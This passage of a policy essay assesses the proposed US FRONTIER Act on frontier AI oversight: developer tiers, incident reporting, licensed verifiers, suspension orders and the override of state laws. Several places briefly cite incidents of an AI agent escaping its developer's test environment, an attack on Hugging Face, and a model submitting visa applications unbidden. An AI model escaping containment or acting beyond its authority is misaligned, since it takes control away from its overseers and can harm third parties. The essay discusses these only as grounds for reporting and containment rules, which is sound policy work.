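Even if the true chance of a catastrophe is one in 50 a year, there is an 82% chance that none will happen in the next ten years, so counting catastrophes would provide very little evidence about the risk. Near misses are much more frequent and could provide more. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers defend SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but the law covers so few near misses that it gives up much of that benefit.

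### The objection that the duties are too light

The proportionality test protects companies from rules that are too heavy, but on its own it does nothing for a public that has too little protection. European human rights law recognises that problem. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip near Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. No court has applied this to AI, but a government that ignored repeated escapes could face a similar claim.

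Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to require far more of developers than the state laws do. Under its proposal, developers would publish safety frameworks that met federal standards and undergo government examinations. They would choose their own accredited verifiers, but the government would assign the audits. They would also disclose every quarter how far they had automated their own research. The group worries that without such rules, the public has only the developers' promises.

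The same arithmetic supports this view if the danger is high. If the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is one in ten each year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The three duties together would cost $26 million and remove about 6% of the risk, so they would be well worth imposing but would leave about $9.4 billion of expected damage. A release condition might cost the five developers $325 million a year, assuming one model each at the earlier figure of $65 million per model. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would save $1 billion. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, it would save only $10 million, and the state should not impose it.

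## A worked assessment of the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House. Two more members from each party joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill combines nearly all the duties in the state laws with the power to make a company stop using a model, which none of those laws contains.

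The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also covered AI education, fraud, data centre energy use and whistleblower protection.

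The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill. The new text may fix some of the problems in the July text.

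### Three tiers of developer

The official July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their computing use, revenue and AI spending.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports on new or substantially changed models; incident reports within 72 hours |
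| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, a fee, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would therefore stay in the bottom tier. It would have to report incidents, but nobody would audit it, even if it had one of the most dangerous models in the country.

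The penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so an incident report that arrives 30 days late could cost a company $30 million. Unlike the state penalties, these also apply to the smallest developers. Fines this large give developers a much stronger reason to report incidents, but they could ruin a small laboratory over an honest disagreement about whether an event had to be reported. A court could set a lower figure, though the bill gives no guidance on how to choose one.

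A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports, license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls this rule-making authority "narrow", although the requirements set under it will largely determine how demanding the frameworks are. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could exempt harmless models but could not extend the law to dangerous models too small to meet the Act's thresholds.

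### Each duty taken through the steps

| Duty | Kind | Liberty burdened | Legal risk | Who gains and who pays | Evidence that it would work | Milder option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Duty to cooperate | The choice to stay silent | Low | The public gains most; each developer pays for its own reports | Fairly good in aviation; voluntary AI reports have missed serious incidents | None that works as well |
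| Transparency report | Disclosure | The choice to stay silent in public | Low for test results, higher for opinions about risk | Customers and researchers gain; developers pay | Thin | Publish results and keep the judgments confidential |
| Framework and audit | Management-based regulation | Some discretion over precautions | Moderate for publishing the framework, low for the audit | The public gains; large developers pay | Depends on the minimum requirements | Random audits or compulsory insurance |
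| Registration and fee | Levy and condition on operating | Very little | Very low | The public gets a register; large developers pay for it | Hardly needed | A fine without a ban on operating |
| Licensed verifier | Private inspection | Control over who sees models and records | Low to moderate | The public gains; the largest developers pay | Little, since the profession barely exists | Less frequent assessments |
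| Suspension order | Restriction | The freedom to develop, sell or use a model | High for provisional orders | The public gains if the danger is real; the developer and its customers lose | None yet | A judge's approval |

The incident reporting requirement is the best part of the bill. Its definition of a critical safety incident follows the state laws closely, but unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. A company would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours even if the thief had not yet used them. The same rule would apply to an agent that escapes from a test.

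The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited in a press release an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment as something that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

Two phrases in the bill still need work. The first is "loss of control", which the bill does not define, so lawyers might disagree about whether the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted were a loss of control or an ordinary mistake. The second is in the requirement that somebody make a model available or use it "in interstate or foreign commerce". American courts read such language broadly, so a prototype that runs only inside a company probably counts, but one more sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

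The federal report is safer than the state ones on compelled speech, because a company can state that somebody stole its weights without giving any opinion about catastrophe. The bill's promise of confidentiality is weaker than it looks. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but not incident reports, which would have to rely on that Act's general protection for trade secrets and confidential business information. Any state attorney general who asks will also get copies. An engineer may write less candidly if she expects 30 state offices to hold her report.

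The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's rule, except that the Under Secretary would set a minimum for what the framework must contain. If that minimum is substantive, the audit is much more likely to be useful. If it only requires a company to describe its procedures, auditors will still be checking the company against its own promises.

The fee is too small to raise much objection. A large developer must register and pay it before operating a frontier model, but it covers only the cost of the register. Congress could fairly charge developers for the staff who read incident reports as well.

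### The licensed verifier

A very large developer must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and reports to the developer and the government at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that response is good enough. The government also receives the verifier's opinion.

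The verifier has to decide whether the developer has reduced the risk enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes easily, although many people would refuse to accept a one-in-100 chance of such a disaster. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count. A developer could weigh its customers' gains against the danger to people who never use the model, which is hard to reconcile with Mill's concern for harm to others.

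A verifier that finds serious problems cannot itself stop a release. The developer faces a penalty if it denies access or fails to file a response, but the bill does not directly require it to follow the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might change this. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

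Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, thinks a "competitive market" of verifiers will keep pace with the science better than a fixed testing method would. It also supports the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves unsound. But developers choose and pay their verifiers, so competition may reward leniency, as it could among Ball's private certifiers.

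The threat of losing a licence is a real check on that, but the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A person injured by a model would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused the injury. A verifier that carelessly missed a fatal flaw would therefore risk its licence but, unlike an insurer, very little of its money.

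The burden of verification seems proportionate, provided that enough competent verifiers exist. The duty now covers only companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If a verifier cost $20 million a year, a company at that threshold would pay 0.6% of its AI spending. Some companies will still object. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The duty starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on the work, so a reluctant Under Secretary could delay it indefinitely.

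### Where cooperation becomes restriction

A company that complies with all the duties discussed so far can keep developing and selling its models. Section 8, by contrast, lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

That phrase is less strict than it sounds. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. The disaster therefore doesn't have to be close, as long as the risk of it is present. A model that could give real help with a pathogen might meet the definition on the day its developer finished training it, even if nobody was planning an attack. Read this way, the power could work like a release condition that an official imposes on one model at a time. A court might give "imminent"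 more weight, but Congress should not rely on that.

The Secretary acts in two stages:

1. **A provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. **A final order** needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding each time.

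The company has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must notify Congress of each order within three days and lift it once the danger has passed. Defying an order can cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

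These are serious safeguards, but they leave a large gap. The Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing, and no court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on claims that the law or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. At the invented figure of $200 million a month, a company could lose $300 million in 45 days before any judge reviewed the evidence. A final order would cost it another $600 million. The bill offers no compensation if the Secretary turns out to be wrong, and Nozick would certainly have objected to that.

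A Supreme Court case about mining suggests that this part of the Act is open to challenge. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Court upheld a power to shut down dangerous mines at once, before any hearing. But a mine operator could get an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days, and could then go to court. Under the Act, a developer might wait 30 days for an answer and still be unable to go to court.

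There is a strong case for letting the Secretary act before a judge reviews the order, since nobody should have to wait for a judge while a model is attacking hospitals. But the need for speed doesn't justify excluding judges for six weeks. Congress could let a provisional order take effect immediately and lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. That change, and a definition that required a disaster to be reasonably close, would make the power much easier to defend as proportionate.

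Section 8 would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the White House informally told a company to hold back a model on that ground, the company could sue. This safeguard is a gain for anyone who, like Pettit, worries about unchecked power. But it would not cover the White House's demand for incident reports, and an official could still cite a different ground, such as export controls.

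The power is also least useful for open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse. An order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer, and it extends to modified versions of the model. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

### Overriding the states

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. According to Trahan's office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the bill because the sponsors had narrowed the override in this way.

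There is a good argument for one national rule. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules among the bill's aims, and there is no benefit in having three separate reports about the same stolen weights. The federal duty to report incidents is also stronger than the state duties it would replace. The drawback is that states would stop experimenting, and Congress could borrow Illinois's audit only because Illinois was free to try it. CSIS describes the states as laboratories that have tried a range of approaches, the more modest of which have become law.

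The wording causes more trouble than the principle:

- **It starts too early.** The override has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish frameworks. For up to six months, a company might have no American office to which it had to report an escaped agent.
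- **It covers too many companies.** The federal duties apply above 10^26 operations, but the override protects developers of AI models of any size. A state could not require a company just below the threshold to report a theft of its weights, and the federal government would not require it either.
- **The word "new" is unclear.** California could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new.
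- **It could outlive the duties that justify it.** The bill has no rule for what survives if a court strikes part of it. Courts usually keep the rest of a statute when they can. If one struck down the federal transparency reports as compelled speech, the ban on state transparency laws might remain, and there would be no expiry date as there was in the June draft.

One sentence could fix most of this by overriding a state duty only for companies that owe an equivalent federal duty, and only while the federal duty is in force.

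### Investigators, money and witnesses

The title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, 2026) is a fair verdict on the July text, which lacks four things.

The Under Secretary would have no general power to investigate. If a small laboratory reported that an agent had escaped, officials could read its account but could not demand the logs. The Under Secretary would have more power over the largest companies, and could order an extra assessment after an incident and see the evidence behind it. OpenAI restricted what METR and Redwood could examine as outside investigators, which it could not have done if this had been law in July.

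The Act also provides no money for the new office apart from the fee for the register. Congress would have to fund it separately, and without staff the office could not read reports or license verifiers.

The sponsors left out the whistleblower protections in their June draft. An engineer could send the Under Secretary a confidential report, as any member of the public may, but the bill does not stop her employer from firing her for it. California's protections would probably survive the override, since they do not require developers to disclose anything. An engineer in San Francisco would therefore be safer than a colleague in a state without such a law.

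Finally, the bill has no containment standard for dangerous tests. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add containment language after the Hugging Face attack. Such language would do more to prevent a repeat than any of the reporting rules, which apply only after something has escaped.

### Anthropic's draft and the Moran bill

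Anthropic's rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, differs on two main points. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could stop a model only after proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates.

Requiring the government to go to court first protects developers better, and it doesn't have to be slow, since American judges can issue emergency orders within hours. Proof is the harder problem, because the company that made an unreleased model has most of the evidence about it. The government would have a fairer chance if it could also get that evidence through something like the FRONTIER Act's extra assessments.

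Licensing evaluators is worth a later start to evaluations here, especially since the requirement applies to the evaluators and leaves developers free to release their models. Without licences, nobody could remove an evaluator that passed every model, and developers would know to hire it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June, is the obvious choice for someone who accepts reporting but not audits or suspension. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days, and the department would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

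Moran's bill would require companies to report dangerous capabilities, including a test result showing that a model can help make a pathogen, which is not an incident under the FRONTIER Act. But its seven-day deadline is long when an agent may still be active on someone else's network. The bill would also let the department decide which models to cover, after consulting developers and other experts. That could cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but no company would know whether it had to report anything until the department had written its rules.
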